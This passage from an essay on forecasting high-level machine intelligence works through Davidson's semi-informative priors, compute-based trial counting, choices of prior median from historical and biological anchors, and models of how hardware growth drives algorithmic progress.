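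A forecaster who is unsure which rule to use can average them, but Davidson points out that the weights should change as failures accumulate. Suppose a forecaster began with equal confidence in the compute rule from the base example and in a calendar rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's central figure for years. The calendar rule gave an 81% chance of reaching 2026 without HLMI and the compute rule only 36%, so the weight on the compute rule should now be 31%. The drop occurs because a median of 40 doublings was the more optimistic guess, and it is not evidence about what drives algorithmic progress.

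### Is research a series of trials?

The compute rule makes three assumptions. Every doubling of compute since the start date had the same chance of producing HLMI, nobody knows what that chance is, and the only evidence about it is that HLMI hasn't arrived.

A constant chance of success per doubling is hard to believe. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however often they tried, because they had no way to generate a steady current. By the 1870s several people had working lamps, and a practical one was almost bound to follow. Looking back, the chance of success for a particular invention usually stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply once the prerequisites are there. Thomas Edison's search for a filament, in which he tried one material after another, does resemble a series of equal trials, but it was only the last stage of the light bulb's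 development. A doubling of compute in 1960 may likewise have had almost no chance of producing high-level machine intelligence.

The rule treats p as constant, but Epoch AI distinguishes p from the forecaster's estimate of it, which falls with each failure. In the base example the estimate has fallen from 1/41 to 1/111. One version of this complaint, that under the rule every failure leaves us exactly where we were before, therefore goes too far. The rule does assume that the problem's difficulty never changes, and Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic.

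One of his replies is to use a late start date. If the count starts at a run of 10²¹ FLOP, C is about 19. With a median of 40 doublings from that run, the chance for the next ten doublings is 14%. He concedes that this is a rough fix, since the true chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped on the chosen date.

A more ambitious reply, which Davidson also discusses in his response to the reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, is to drop the assumption of repeated trials but keep the formula. The formula implies a probability distribution over the total number of doublings HLMI needs. With M = 40, half the probability lies in the first 40 doublings, a sixth in the next 40 and a third beyond that. One can accept this distribution as a statement of ignorance without believing that AI development is a series of trials. Davidson argues that any other sensible distribution would change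 his probability for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided it started from the same views about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast inputs will grow.

Davidson admits that the argument isn't conclusive. The main exception is a probability distribution that makes success much more likely in one period than in those around it. He rules this out because nobody in 1956 had reason to single out 2020 to 2036. That seems right for years but less convincing for compute, because somebody who knew nothing about modern AI could still have guessed that machines would start to succeed when they had about as much computation as a brain. Training runs entered that range about ten years ago.

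### Where the first trial begins

The probability assigned to a "first trial" of HLMI in 1956 affects forecasts 70 doublings later, which may seem odd because nobody ran such a trial.

The size of the trial doesn't affect the result. In the formula k/(C + M + k), all three quantities are amounts of growth in compute, so the unit cancels. Measured in factors of ten, C is 21.1, M is 12.0 and the next ten doublings are 3.0, which again gives 8.3%. Davidson's compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest training run, about 70 of which make a doubling, and it also gives 8.3%. Under Laplace's rule the result does depend on the unit, because the rule fixes the first-trial probability at 1/2 for every unit. Davidson chooses that probability to fit the unit, so it is another way of expressing M.

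After 70 failures, M also has less influence on the estimate, because the failures account for most of it. Halving M to 20 raises the chance for the next ten doublings from 8.3% to 10%, and doubling it to 80 lowers the chance to 6.3%.

The start date can't be defended in the same way. Moving it from one dollar of compute to 10²¹ FLOP raised the forecast by about 70% in the example above, and which date is right can't be settled mathematically. To decide when failure became informative, a forecaster needs a view about how AI works, which the method was meant to avoid.

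### Several abilities at once

HLMI may need several separate abilities, such as planning over months, learning from few examples and dealing with people. If each has its own difficulty, the chance of having all of them is the product of their individual probabilities, which is very small if each is small. Whether this should make a forecaster expect HLMI much later depends on what the forecaster knows about the missing abilities.

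Suppose that HLMI needs two abilities, that each follows its own compute rule, and that the amounts of compute they need are independent. For the overall median to stay at 40 doublings, each ability must have a median of about 16.6. If after 70 doublings the forecaster knows only that at least one ability is still missing, the chance of reaching HLMI in the next ten doublings is 9.4%, slightly more than the 8.3% for a single ability. If the forecaster knows that both are missing, the chance is 1.1%.

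Davidson found the same pattern when he counted in years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% for a single task. It rose to 5.4% for two tasks and 6.9% for a hundred, with the chance of success in the first hundred years held fixed. Requiring many tasks makes early success less likely, which moves probability to later decades, including the present one. He also simulated steps that researchers must complete in order. With ten steps, the yearly chance starts very low but overtakes that of the simple rule after about 50 years.

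These results depend on not knowing how many tasks are left. In another calculation, Davidson gave each remaining task a first-trial probability of 1/2 and assumed that researchers had failed at it for 64 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% with one task remaining, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. It made no difference whether there had originally been three tasks or a thousand, because the tasks were assumed to be independent, so 997 successes are no evidence about the last three.

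That is too strong for AI, as Davidson recognises. When one large training run improves a system's coding, writing and planning together, the amounts of compute these abilities need are probably correlated. In the two-ability example, someone who is sure both abilities are missing should therefore put the chance higher than 1.1%, and quite possibly several times higher.

### How capable AI already is

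The compute rule uses no evidence about what AI systems can do, so it would give the same 8.3% even if the largest model of 2026 could barely complete a sentence. Davidson left this evidence out because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could adjust. He says that relying on such a rule when better evidence exists is like using it to forecast the release date of an iPhone that has already been announced.

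In 2021 he thought the omission made near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were "not close to matching human performance" in many areas, such as being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. He suggested correcting for this by assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

By late 2026 that correction no longer applies, and the omission probably has the opposite effect. AI systems now do original scientific research, so at least one of his examples is out of date. Being a good parent was never part of HLMI, but running a company is, as are many jobs that depend on months of dealing with other people, so the gap has not closed. It is much smaller than it was in 2021, though, and a forecast that ignores this leaves out the most important development since then.

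A forecaster can't offset the 70 failures by choosing a more optimistic prior. The failures remain in the formula, so even if M is close to zero, the chance of success in the next ten doublings can't exceed 10/80, or 12.5%. Starting the count at 10²¹ FLOP raises that limit to about 34%.

The evidence has to be added separately, through Bayes' rule. A chance of 8.3% is odds of 1 to 11. If a forecaster thinks today's capabilities would be ten times as likely in a world where HLMI is less than ten doublings away as in one where it is further off, the odds become 10 to 11, and the probability 48%. If the factor is five, the probability is 31%. A sceptic who thinks that current systems lack something essential, and that their impressive results are slightly more typical of a world where HLMI is far away, might choose a factor of one-half and arrive at 4%. Changing M from 20 to 80 moved the forecast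 by less than four percentage points, so in late 2026 most of the disagreement about the next ten doublings is about this factor, which the compute rule can't be used to set.

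## How many doublings to expect at the outset

The base example sets the prior median M at 40 doublings only as an illustration. A forecaster who wants a date has to choose M as if standing at the start date, before anyone had tried to build high-level machine intelligence. To choose it, Davidson and the MTAIR team draw on other inventions, earlier upheavals in human history, the productivity of researchers and the computation in brains. Their medians range from 7 doublings to more than 180.

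### Ambitious scientific projects

MTAIR compares HLMI with ambitious projects that scientists and engineers have seriously pursued. In its sample list of three, nuclear energy took roughly 8 years and the internet about 30, while cancer researchers have looked for a cure for about 50 years without finding one. That makes two successes in 88 years of effort, which is 2.3% a year, or one success per 44 years, so MTAIR uses 44 years as the median for HLMI.

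Three projects are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the result depends on which projects are included. Physicists have pursued fusion power for about 70 years without building a working power station. Adding fusion would lower the rate to 1.3% a year and raise the median to 79 years.

Davidson was more cautious about the same kind of project. He lists 11 scientific and technological advances with a median completion time of 75 years, but because the list includes only successes, it overstates how often such projects succeed. To allow for this, his conservative estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, which gives a 25% chance of AGI within a century. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, which gives an even chance within about 50 years, and he thinks anything higher would be difficult to justify. MTAIR's sample figure of 2.3%, about 1 in 44, is slightly higher than his optimistic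 estimate.

He checked his range against other comparisons. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a probability below 1 in 130. He also counted about ten transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. Since he expected fewer than one success every twenty years from all ten together, he took 1 in 100 as a rough upper limit for each.

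He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak. His reviewers proposed less favorable comparisons, including immortality and turning lead into gold. Epoch AI considers the choice of comparisons one of the most important parts of the method, but it is also the part with the least data behind it.

### Years of research and doublings of compute

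All of these rates are per year, but the compute rule requires a number of doublings. MTAIR suggests asking how many years a typical ambitious project needs to make as much technological progress as AI makes in one doubling of compute. If that takes y years, the number of doublings is M = 44/y. One year gives 44 doublings, which is close to the base example, while five months gives 106 and three years gives 15. The team did not choose a value for y, and it is hard to see where one would come from.

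Taking y from AI's own history only restates the calendar rule in different units and adds no information about how much a doubling of compute contributes. Compute has doubled about once a year since 1956, so one doubling is worth one year if AI has advanced as fast as a typical ambitious project. Using today's pace of 2.3 doublings a year would instead give an M of 101, and the examples of nuclear energy and the internet give no basis for choosing which period to use.

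Estimating y independently would require a common measure of technological progress. We would have to measure how far nuclear physics advanced between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first reactor in 1942, and then how many doublings of compute it took for AI to advance as far. Without such a measure, two people who agree on the 2.3% can still disagree about M by a factor of five or more.

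### Transformations of civilisation

MTAIR's other comparison is with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, the only two events the team considers transformative enough to use. The team counts doublings of the world economy rather than years, because the hundreds of thousands of years of slow growth before farming would far outnumber all the years since.

The economy doubled between two and ten times before the Agricultural Revolution, depending on whether the count starts with *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago or the genus *Homo* about two million years ago. MTAIR takes the midpoint, six, and adds about eight doublings between the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Two transformations in fourteen doublings gives a 14% chance of a transformation per doubling, or a median of seven doublings.

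These figures are uncertain because, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes, the usual series for world output combines population estimates with crude guesses at income per person. Still, the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found similar numbers by fitting a few periods of steady exponential growth to two million years of output. In his preferred model, hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6. The uncertainty about early humans also has a limited effect on the median, which rises only from five to nine when the estimate for that period goes from two doublings to ten.

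The absence of HLMI so far is unsurprising if progress is measured by economic growth. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* dates the completed doublings of world output to 1860, 1900, 1940, 1960, 1975 and 1995. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's report, puts output in 2019 at twice its level in 2000. These figures imply just under seven doublings since about 1840, when MTAIR considers the Industrial Revolution to have ended. With a median of seven doublings to HLMI, the chance of getting this far without it was 51%. Ten more years of 3% annual growth would add 0.43 doublings and a 3% chance of HLMI.

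Hanson counts more doublings for industry, over nine, because he compares output with what farming alone would have produced. If industry had lasted only as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next transformation would have come in 1976 or 1996.

### Replacing world output with compute

If hardware drives algorithmic progress, MTAIR keeps the median of seven doublings but applies it to compute instead of economic output. The team admits that this may look absurd, since compute has grown so much faster than the economy, but argues that each transformation depends on growth in its main input. Before farming, that input was arguably the number of people, and before industry it was the size of the economy. World output can serve as a measure of both, because income per person hardly changed before farming. For HLMI, the main input would be compute, and counting economic doublings would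 miss most of its growth.

The principle is reasonable, but seven doublings is the wrong median once the input changes. Under MTAIR, the start date should match the one for the earlier transformations, which means counting from about 1840, when people did calculations by hand. Suppose a dollar then paid for a day of a clerk's work, or 600 calculations. A dollar in 1956 bought about 650,000 FLOP, which is ten doublings more. With a median of seven, the rule gives HLMI a 59% chance of arriving before the Dartmouth workshop.

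Starting from one dollar of compute in 1956 avoids that result but produces another that is almost as strange. Seven doublings lead to 83 million FLOP, less than a phone performs in a second. Nobody who understood the problem in 1956 should have thought there was an even chance that this much computation would let a machine do nearly all human intellectual work.

Hanson's history offers some support for the swap. He tentatively suggests that the spread of scientific knowledge lies behind industrial growth. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and every 15 years after that, or about nine times by 1840. World output doubled only once or twice in the same period. So a fast-growing input may have gone through roughly as many doublings before industry as the whole economy did over a longer period. But the match depends on starting in 1650, when journals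 barely existed, and on knowing in hindsight that journals were the right input to count.

Hanson also cautions that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but nearly all of them slow down when they become large relative to it. Only a handful have raised the growth rate of the rest of the economy to their own. The past transformations are therefore weak evidence about how many doublings of a fast-growing part to expect.

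A more defensible conversion would use the number of doublings of compute that have accompanied each doubling of economic output. Since 1956 the economy has doubled a little less than four times and compute about seventy times, a ratio of roughly 18 to one. Seven economic doublings then become about 130 doublings of compute, and the chance of HLMI in the next ten falls from 11.5% to 4.8%. This method has the same weakness as using AI's own history to convert project-years, because it assumes that the average past pace was typical. But it avoids assuming that a doubling of compute changes as much as a doubling of economic output.

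### Research effort and the ratio X

Davidson uses the amount of research done to convert years into doublings of compute. He assumes that the total research done so far in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth rate of the American research workforce between 1930 and 2014. A first-trial probability of 1/300 a year gives a median of 299 years, during which total research would double 18 times at that rate.

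He then needs an exchange rate between research and compute. He calls it X and defines it as the number of doublings of compute that bring AGI as close as one doubling of total research does. So M is about 18X. If technological level is proportional to RᵃCᵇ, where R is total research and C here is the compute of the largest run, then X = a/b. (A footnote in the version on Open Philanthropy's site has the fraction upside down.)

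His estimate of X comes from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44 over seven years, which is 5.5 doublings. If AI research grew by 11% a year, total research doubled about once in that time, which gives an X of about 5.5. The true value could be higher, since the comparison leaves out the new kinds of systems that researchers invent. He rounded to 5 for his central estimate.

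The table shows his results for a first-trial probability of 1/300 on the lower of his two spending paths.

| X | M | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 doublings | 13% |
| 5 | 91 doublings | 7% |
| 10 | 182 doublings | 4.4% |

A tenfold change in X changes the forecast only threefold, because the sum always includes the 59 doublings that had already failed by 2020. The growth rate of a typical field matters about as much as X. Davidson tried 8.6% a year as a high alternative, which would double every M in the table.

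Davidson argues that an X of 5.5 is compatible with compute driving most progress, because compute can grow much faster than research does. After 2012, the compute used in large training runs doubled about every six months, or 13 or 14 times in seven years. Even if each of those doublings was worth less than a fifth of a doubling of research, together they contributed more than twice as much as one doubling of research.

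A deeper difficulty is that Davidson's calculation attributes the whole 44-fold gain to researchers, while under the hardware-driven assumption most of it came from more hardware. If half of the gain came from research and half from the growth of compute, a doubling of research is worth about 2.75 doublings of effective compute, and a doubling of compute is worth 1.2 (one directly and 0.2 through better algorithms). X then falls to about 2.3 and M to about 41, close to the base example. If all of the gain came from compute, X would be zero, making M zero too, and the method would break down.

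So we can't choose X until we decide whether hardware drives algorithmic progress. An M of 91 is hard to reconcile with a strong belief that it does. Someone who holds that belief should use a smaller X and accept that seventy failures are more surprising.

### Computation in brains and in evolution

Davidson also set M directly from amounts of computation in biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years. His lifetime anchor gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses that much. That amount is 60 doublings from the compute one dollar bought in 1956. Grok 4 used 500 times as much, which is nine doublings past this median.

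The evolutionary anchor uses Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in our ancestry. Davidson combines it with the late start date, a run of 10²¹ FLOP, which gives 66 doublings.

The two medians are almost equal, but on the lower spending path the evolutionary anchor gave a higher forecast for 2036 (13%) than the lifetime anchor did (8.9%). This is because the evolutionary anchor starts later, so it had only eight failures by 2020, compared with 59 for the lifetime anchor.

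Davidson chose not to combine the lifetime anchor with the late start. Only ten doublings separate 10²¹ from 10²⁴ FLOP, and assuming a 50% chance of success within that narrow range would have raised his forecast for 2036 to between 30 and 50%. The two ideas also conflict, because someone who expects AGI at around lifetime compute should allow that it might run on far less computation than a brain, and the late start rules this out.

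Human engineers might also be far more efficient than evolution. MTAIR, which uses the same anchor elsewhere in its model, plans to divide the anchor by a speed-up factor, because engineers could use smaller populations, select directly for intelligence and test each creature briefly instead of simulating its whole life. A thousandfold speed-up would reduce M by ten doublings, and a millionfold speed-up would reduce it to 46.

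MTAIR already uses similar anchors to estimate the compute needed for HLMI. Using these anchors to set M would therefore let a mistaken guess about the brain affect both that forecast and the one from the compute rule. Davidson noticed a milder version of this problem. He called the biological hypotheses speculative and said they departed from the spirit of his report, but kept them partly because the results were close to those he got from X.

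### An even spread over compute

The evolutionary estimate is a strange basis for a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP. If blind selection produced human intelligence with that much computation, most people would expect engineers to succeed with less, and would put the probability of success by 10⁴¹ FLOP well above 50%.

The compute rule works badly for such confidence. To make success 90% likely between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, M has to be about 7 doublings, which puts the median at 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. Under the rule, someone who was confident only about the far end of the range would have to be confident about the near end too.

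Davidson's even, or log-uniform, spread avoids this by giving 4% to each order of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. The evolutionary anchor gives 4.8% to the order of magnitude just above 10²¹ and 1.3% to the one just below 10⁴¹.

The failures up to 2020 raised his 4% to about 4.5%, and the figure after Grok 4 is 5.2%. Ten more doublings cover three orders of magnitude, which gives the 16% chance mentioned earlier.

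The 16% chance for the next ten doublings assumes that 20% of the probability lies beyond 10⁴¹ FLOP. The chance rises to 18% if 10% lies beyond it and falls to 11% if 40% does. But if someone takes the evolutionary estimate seriously as an upper limit, the even spread describes their beliefs better than any value of M does.

### Why the estimate rose from 4% to 15%

Davidson counted trials in years, research and compute, and gave a range for each. A research trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that AI researchers have worked. The central column shows his main estimates of AGI by 2036.

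| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest run's compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Using research trials doubles the central estimate. AI research has grown at about 11% a year, faster than the 4.3% assumed for a typical field, so more trials occur before 2036.

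Switching from years to doublings of compute accounts for the first part of the rise from 4% to 15%. It raises the estimate to about 10%, averaged over both spending paths, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, an X of 5 and the count still starting in 1956. The estimate rises because 16 years are only 5% of the 299-year median, while the 11 to 21 doublings he expected in those years are 12% to 23% of the 91-doubling median.

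Most of the remaining rise comes from the later start date. Davidson gave equal weight to four ways of setting the prior. The ratio X and the lifetime anchor, which count from 1956, gave about 11% and 12%. The evolutionary anchor and the even spread, which count from 10²¹ FLOP, gave about 18% and 22%. The four average about 15%.

So about a third of the gap between 4% and 15% comes from treating twentieth-century AI research as uninformative, and has little to do with whether compute drives progress. Davidson could also have used a late start when counting in years, and starting in 2000 raises his high estimate for years from 9% to 12%.

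### What seventy failures do to each prior

The effect of M on today's forecast is easiest to see by comparing a small, a medium and a large value. MTAIR's swap gives an M of 7, and the ratio X gives an M of about 150 when X is 8. All the figures assume 70 failed doublings.

| M | Chance of success in the first ten doublings, seen from the start date | Chance of no success in 70 doublings | Chance of success in the next ten |
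|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 59% | 9% | 11.5% |
| 40 | 20% | 36% | 8.3% |
| 150 | 6.3% | 68% | 4.3% |

At the outset, the most optimistic forecaster's probability of success within ten doublings is more than nine times the most pessimistic forecaster's. After seventy doublings without success, the ratio for the next ten is less than three. The optimist's median wait has grown elevenfold, from 7 doublings to 77, while the pessimist's has grown by less than half, from 150 to 220.

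This makes the forecast less sensitive to M, which helps because the methods for choosing M disagree badly. Some values of M are still more believable than others. Someone who started with a median of 7 would have given what has happened a 9% chance. They can still apply the formula and get 11.5%, but the record is also evidence against their prior, and the formula for a single M doesn't account for that.

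### Weighting several priors

A forecaster who is unsure of M can start with several values, give each a weight, multiply each weight by the chance of seventy failures under that M, and rescale the weights to sum to 100%. If 7, 40 and 150 each start with a weight of a third, the weights become 8%, 32% and 60%. The chance of HLMI in the next ten doublings is then 6.2%, compared with 8.1% if the weights had stayed at a third.

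Davidson shows that fixed weights lead to contradictions. For example, a button might either make a sound half the time or never make one, with both possibilities equally likely. Someone who never changes those weights puts the chance of a sound at 25% on every press. That implies a 58% chance of hearing at least one sound in three presses, which contradicts their belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound. They should instead become more confident after each silent press that it never will.

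In his tests, reweighting mattered mainly when the mixture included very optimistic priors. He counted trials in years and started with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weight on 1/10 had dropped to 7.4%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 5.4%, compared with 9.5% with fixed weights. With only 1/100 and 1/1000 in the mixture, reweighting changed the result by less than one percentage point.

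Reweighting doesn't always lower the forecast. The table brings the four priors behind Davidson's 15% up to date.

| Prior | Start of the count | Chance of no success so far | Chance of success in the next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio X = 5 (M = 91) | 1956 | 57% | 5.8% |
| Lifetime anchor (M = 60) | 1956 | 46% | 7.1% |
| Evolutionary anchor (M = 66) | 10²¹ FLOP | 78% | 10.5% |
| Even spread | 10²¹ FLOP | 77% | 16% |

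Weighted equally, these priors give a 9.8% chance of high-level machine intelligence within the next ten doublings of compute. Reweighting them by the probability each gave to the failure so far raises this to 10.4%, because the priors with a late start gave that failure a higher probability and also give higher forecasts.

Some of that credit is undeserved. A prior that starts at 10²¹ FLOP gives the first fifty doublings no chance of success, so it loses no weight when they fail. That would be fair if someone had chosen the prior in 1956, but forecasters chose it much more recently, when they already knew that those doublings had failed. A cautious forecaster could give late-start priors less weight at the outset, but how much less is a matter of judgement. If the two late-start priors together began with a quarter of the weight instead of half, the reweighted forecast would be 8.6%.

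## How more hardware could lead to better algorithms

Davidson's ratio X, and therefore the prior M, depends on how much of the improvement in algorithms came from hardware. This question predates large language models and arose from a coincidence.

### A coincidence from 2013

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared progress in software and hardware in fields such as chess, factoring large numbers and simulating physics. Gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and faster computers seemed to account for roughly half of that.

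Hanson found it puzzling that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, because huge companies develop chips through tightly coordinated research, while most algorithms come from small groups who copy one another's tricks. He considered several explanations, including that digital technologies in general improve quickly. The one that best fitted what he had heard about algorithm design was that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but can't explore most of them until they have faster computers.

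The match between hardware and software progress was never very exact. Grace warned that people tend to report on fields where software has improved unusually fast. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. Competitions are less prone to this bias because nobody chooses them after seeing the results. In contests for programs that solve logic problems, performance improved by only 5 to 15% a year. Compute per dollar improved by about 48% a year between 1956 and 2020, so on a logarithmic scale those software gains were between an eighth and about a third as large.

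AI Impacts pointed out in 2017 that nobody had updated these findings since 2013, and that progress in machine learning had sped up since then. But newer estimates for language models still fall within Grace's range. Ho and colleagues, whose figures Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain, estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic efficiency grew 62% as much as compute.

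But in AI, the pace of algorithmic progress is now closer to the growth in training compute than to the improvement in chips. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is almost three times as large as the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, and about two-thirds as large as the yearly growth in training compute. That counts against the idea that software and chips improve at similar rates because both are digital. It fits equally well with the idea that researchers need compute to find better methods and the idea that money pays for both better algorithms and more compute, since most of the growth in training compute comes from larger budgets.

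### What experiments need

Researchers usually test a new method by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing the results. Limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues, especially when developing a method means training large models.

Suppose a laboratory has 10²⁵ FLOP a year for experiments and each experiment takes 10²² FLOP. It can run 1,000 experiments a year. With five times as much compute, it can run 5,000, or 1,000 that are each five times as large. Chess programmers benefited similarly when faster machines helped them refine the formulas their programs used to judge a position.

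More compute speeds up research in this way only if small tests are informative. If researchers can trust a test only when it uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run, the compute needed for each test grows as fast as the largest run, and more hardware would not allow more tests. A laboratory whose experiments use ten times the compute of its largest run each year could run 1,000 tests a year, whether its compute grows fivefold a year or stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs get larger.

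### Methods that need scale

Some algorithms are useful only on large computers. Suppose an old algorithm takes N² steps to process N items, and a new one takes 1,000N. With 100 items the new algorithm is ten times slower, but with a million items it is 1,000 times faster. People may know such an algorithm for decades before anyone has a computer that can process enough items to make it worth using.

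The Transformer, a design for language models, is a real example of an algorithm whose advantage grew with compute alone. It replaced the LSTM, a leading design before 2017 that reads text one word at a time. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

Hardware also affects which methods researchers notice. Suppose a method saves 5% of the compute in a small run and 50% in a run a million times larger. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results by chance, so a researcher who has only enough hardware for small runs may well miss the 5% saving and discard the method, while the saving in the large run would be easy to see.

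Researchers also choose what to work on to suit their hardware. During training, a Transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that perform thousands of operations in parallel. An LSTM processes the words one at a time. A researcher with a warehouse full of such chips has good reason to look for more methods like the Transformer, while a university group with eight of them has more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

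### Algorithms that wait for hardware

Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show how far this dependence on scale could go. Write Q for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute. The usual assumption is

Q = A × T,

so better algorithms always help. The toy model replaces this with

Q = min(A, T) × T.

Better algorithms now raise capability only until A reaches T. With T = 100, increasing A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but increasing A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute then grows tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, to 1,000,000, because the laboratory can use the algorithms it already had.

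When algorithms are ahead of compute (T), capability equals T². This is the purest form of the hardware-driven assumption, because doubling compute quadruples capability and researchers can't raise capability while compute stays fixed. When algorithms lag behind compute, new ideas can raise capability again. Cunningham and colleagues present the formula as an extreme case rather than a description of real AI development.

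They also suggest that past methods favour large scale "because we have been scaling compute". In principle, researchers could already know exactly how to build superintelligence and be waiting only for a big enough computer. Perhaps they aren't in that position because people with small computers have no incentive to look for such a design and no way to check that it works. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups to some extent already do.

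This weakens the case for expecting a standstill. While compute was growing fast, researchers found many methods that need scale, and they would look for other kinds if that growth stopped. They might not find as much, and the leading laboratories have had little practice at looking for such methods.

### An equation for research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the link between experiments and algorithms with an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for research in general:

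dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here E is experiment compute, λ measures how much a larger E speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Both constants are positive. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling experiment compute doubles the pace. If β is 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth rate falls as A grows.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiment compute raises it, and past success lowers it. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

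d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_E − β g_A,

where g_E is the growth rate of experiment compute. If g_A is below (λ/β) g_E, the right-hand side is positive and g_A rises. If g_A is above that value, it falls. In the long run it therefore settles at

g_A = (λ/β) g_E.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, approaches λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any gap between g_A and this value closes within months while compute grows as fast as it does now. If experiment compute grows fivefold a year, a λ/β of about 0.68 gives threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. If compute growth then slows to half that rate on a log scale, or 2.2-fold a year, algorithmic progress eventually slows to 1.7-fold a year.

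If E stays constant, the equation implies that laboratories keep finding improvements, but more and more slowly. If algorithmic efficiency were tripling every year when compute stopped growing, it would rise 12-fold over the next ten years with β = 1 and 42-fold with β = 0.5. If it kept tripling every year, it would rise 59,000-fold.

At constant compute, the made-up project that needs 10,000 times more effective compute than it has would wait about 9,000 years if β is 1, about 180 years if β is 0.5, and 33 years if β is 0.25. For anyone forecasting this century, the first two waits are practically the same as never, but the third is not. A period of steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio λ/β, not β itself, so two forecasters could agree on everything that happened while compute was growing and still disagree by centuries about what happens if it stops.

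### Davidson's shortcut

Davidson counts only growth in the largest training run, leaving out experiments and the stock of ideas. This is a reasonable shortcut as long as laboratories divide their compute between experiments and final runs in constant proportions. Both amounts then grow at the same rate, and in the long run each doubling of the largest run comes with λ/β doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

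The shortcut fails when the share of compute used for experiments changes. Suppose a laboratory uses 10 units of compute for its final run and 90 for experiments. A year later it has 500 units, but its final run still takes only 10. Experiment compute has grown 5.4-fold, so with a λ/β of 0.68 the equation implies that algorithms will eventually become about three times as efficient. Davidson's rule gives zero trials in this case, as it does for GPT-5.

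### Researchers or computers?

An equation with compute as its only input leaves out the people who have the ideas. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version with both, in which E^(1−α) L^α takes the place of E, and L is the number of researchers. The long-run result becomes

g_A = (λ/β) [(1 − α) g_E + α g_L].

For OpenAI, they use an earlier estimate by Ho and Whitfill, in which α is about 0.67 and λ/β is about 0.95. With these values, a 1% increase in staff speeds up research about twice as much as a 1% increase in experiment compute. But compute has grown much faster than staff. If experiment compute grows fivefold a year and staff grows 1.6-fold (their figure for OpenAI), compute accounts for 63% of algorithmic progress.

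Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, which would put compute's share between 53% and 42%. On these figures, whether hardware is the main driver can depend on how fast laboratories have been hiring.

Readers of Yudkowsky's (2021) essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* had the same dispute without the equation. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that published Grace's study, argued against forecasts that date AGI by the computation in human brains. Nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts, which is roughly what a brain runs on. He saw no better reason to expect it when computers can perform as many operations as a brain, since machines would use those operations very differently, and the number they need depends on how well their designers understand intelligence.

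The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that forecasters should focus mostly on compute because it has changed the most. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour put into AI had grown by only a few. Shulman also thought software gains that depend on hardware should be attributed to hardware.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, objected that constant labour does not mean constant algorithms, because a fixed number of researchers still produces new ideas every year. The equation supports this point. She also doubted that more compute could make old methods competitive, and asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, could rival GPT-3 at any scale.

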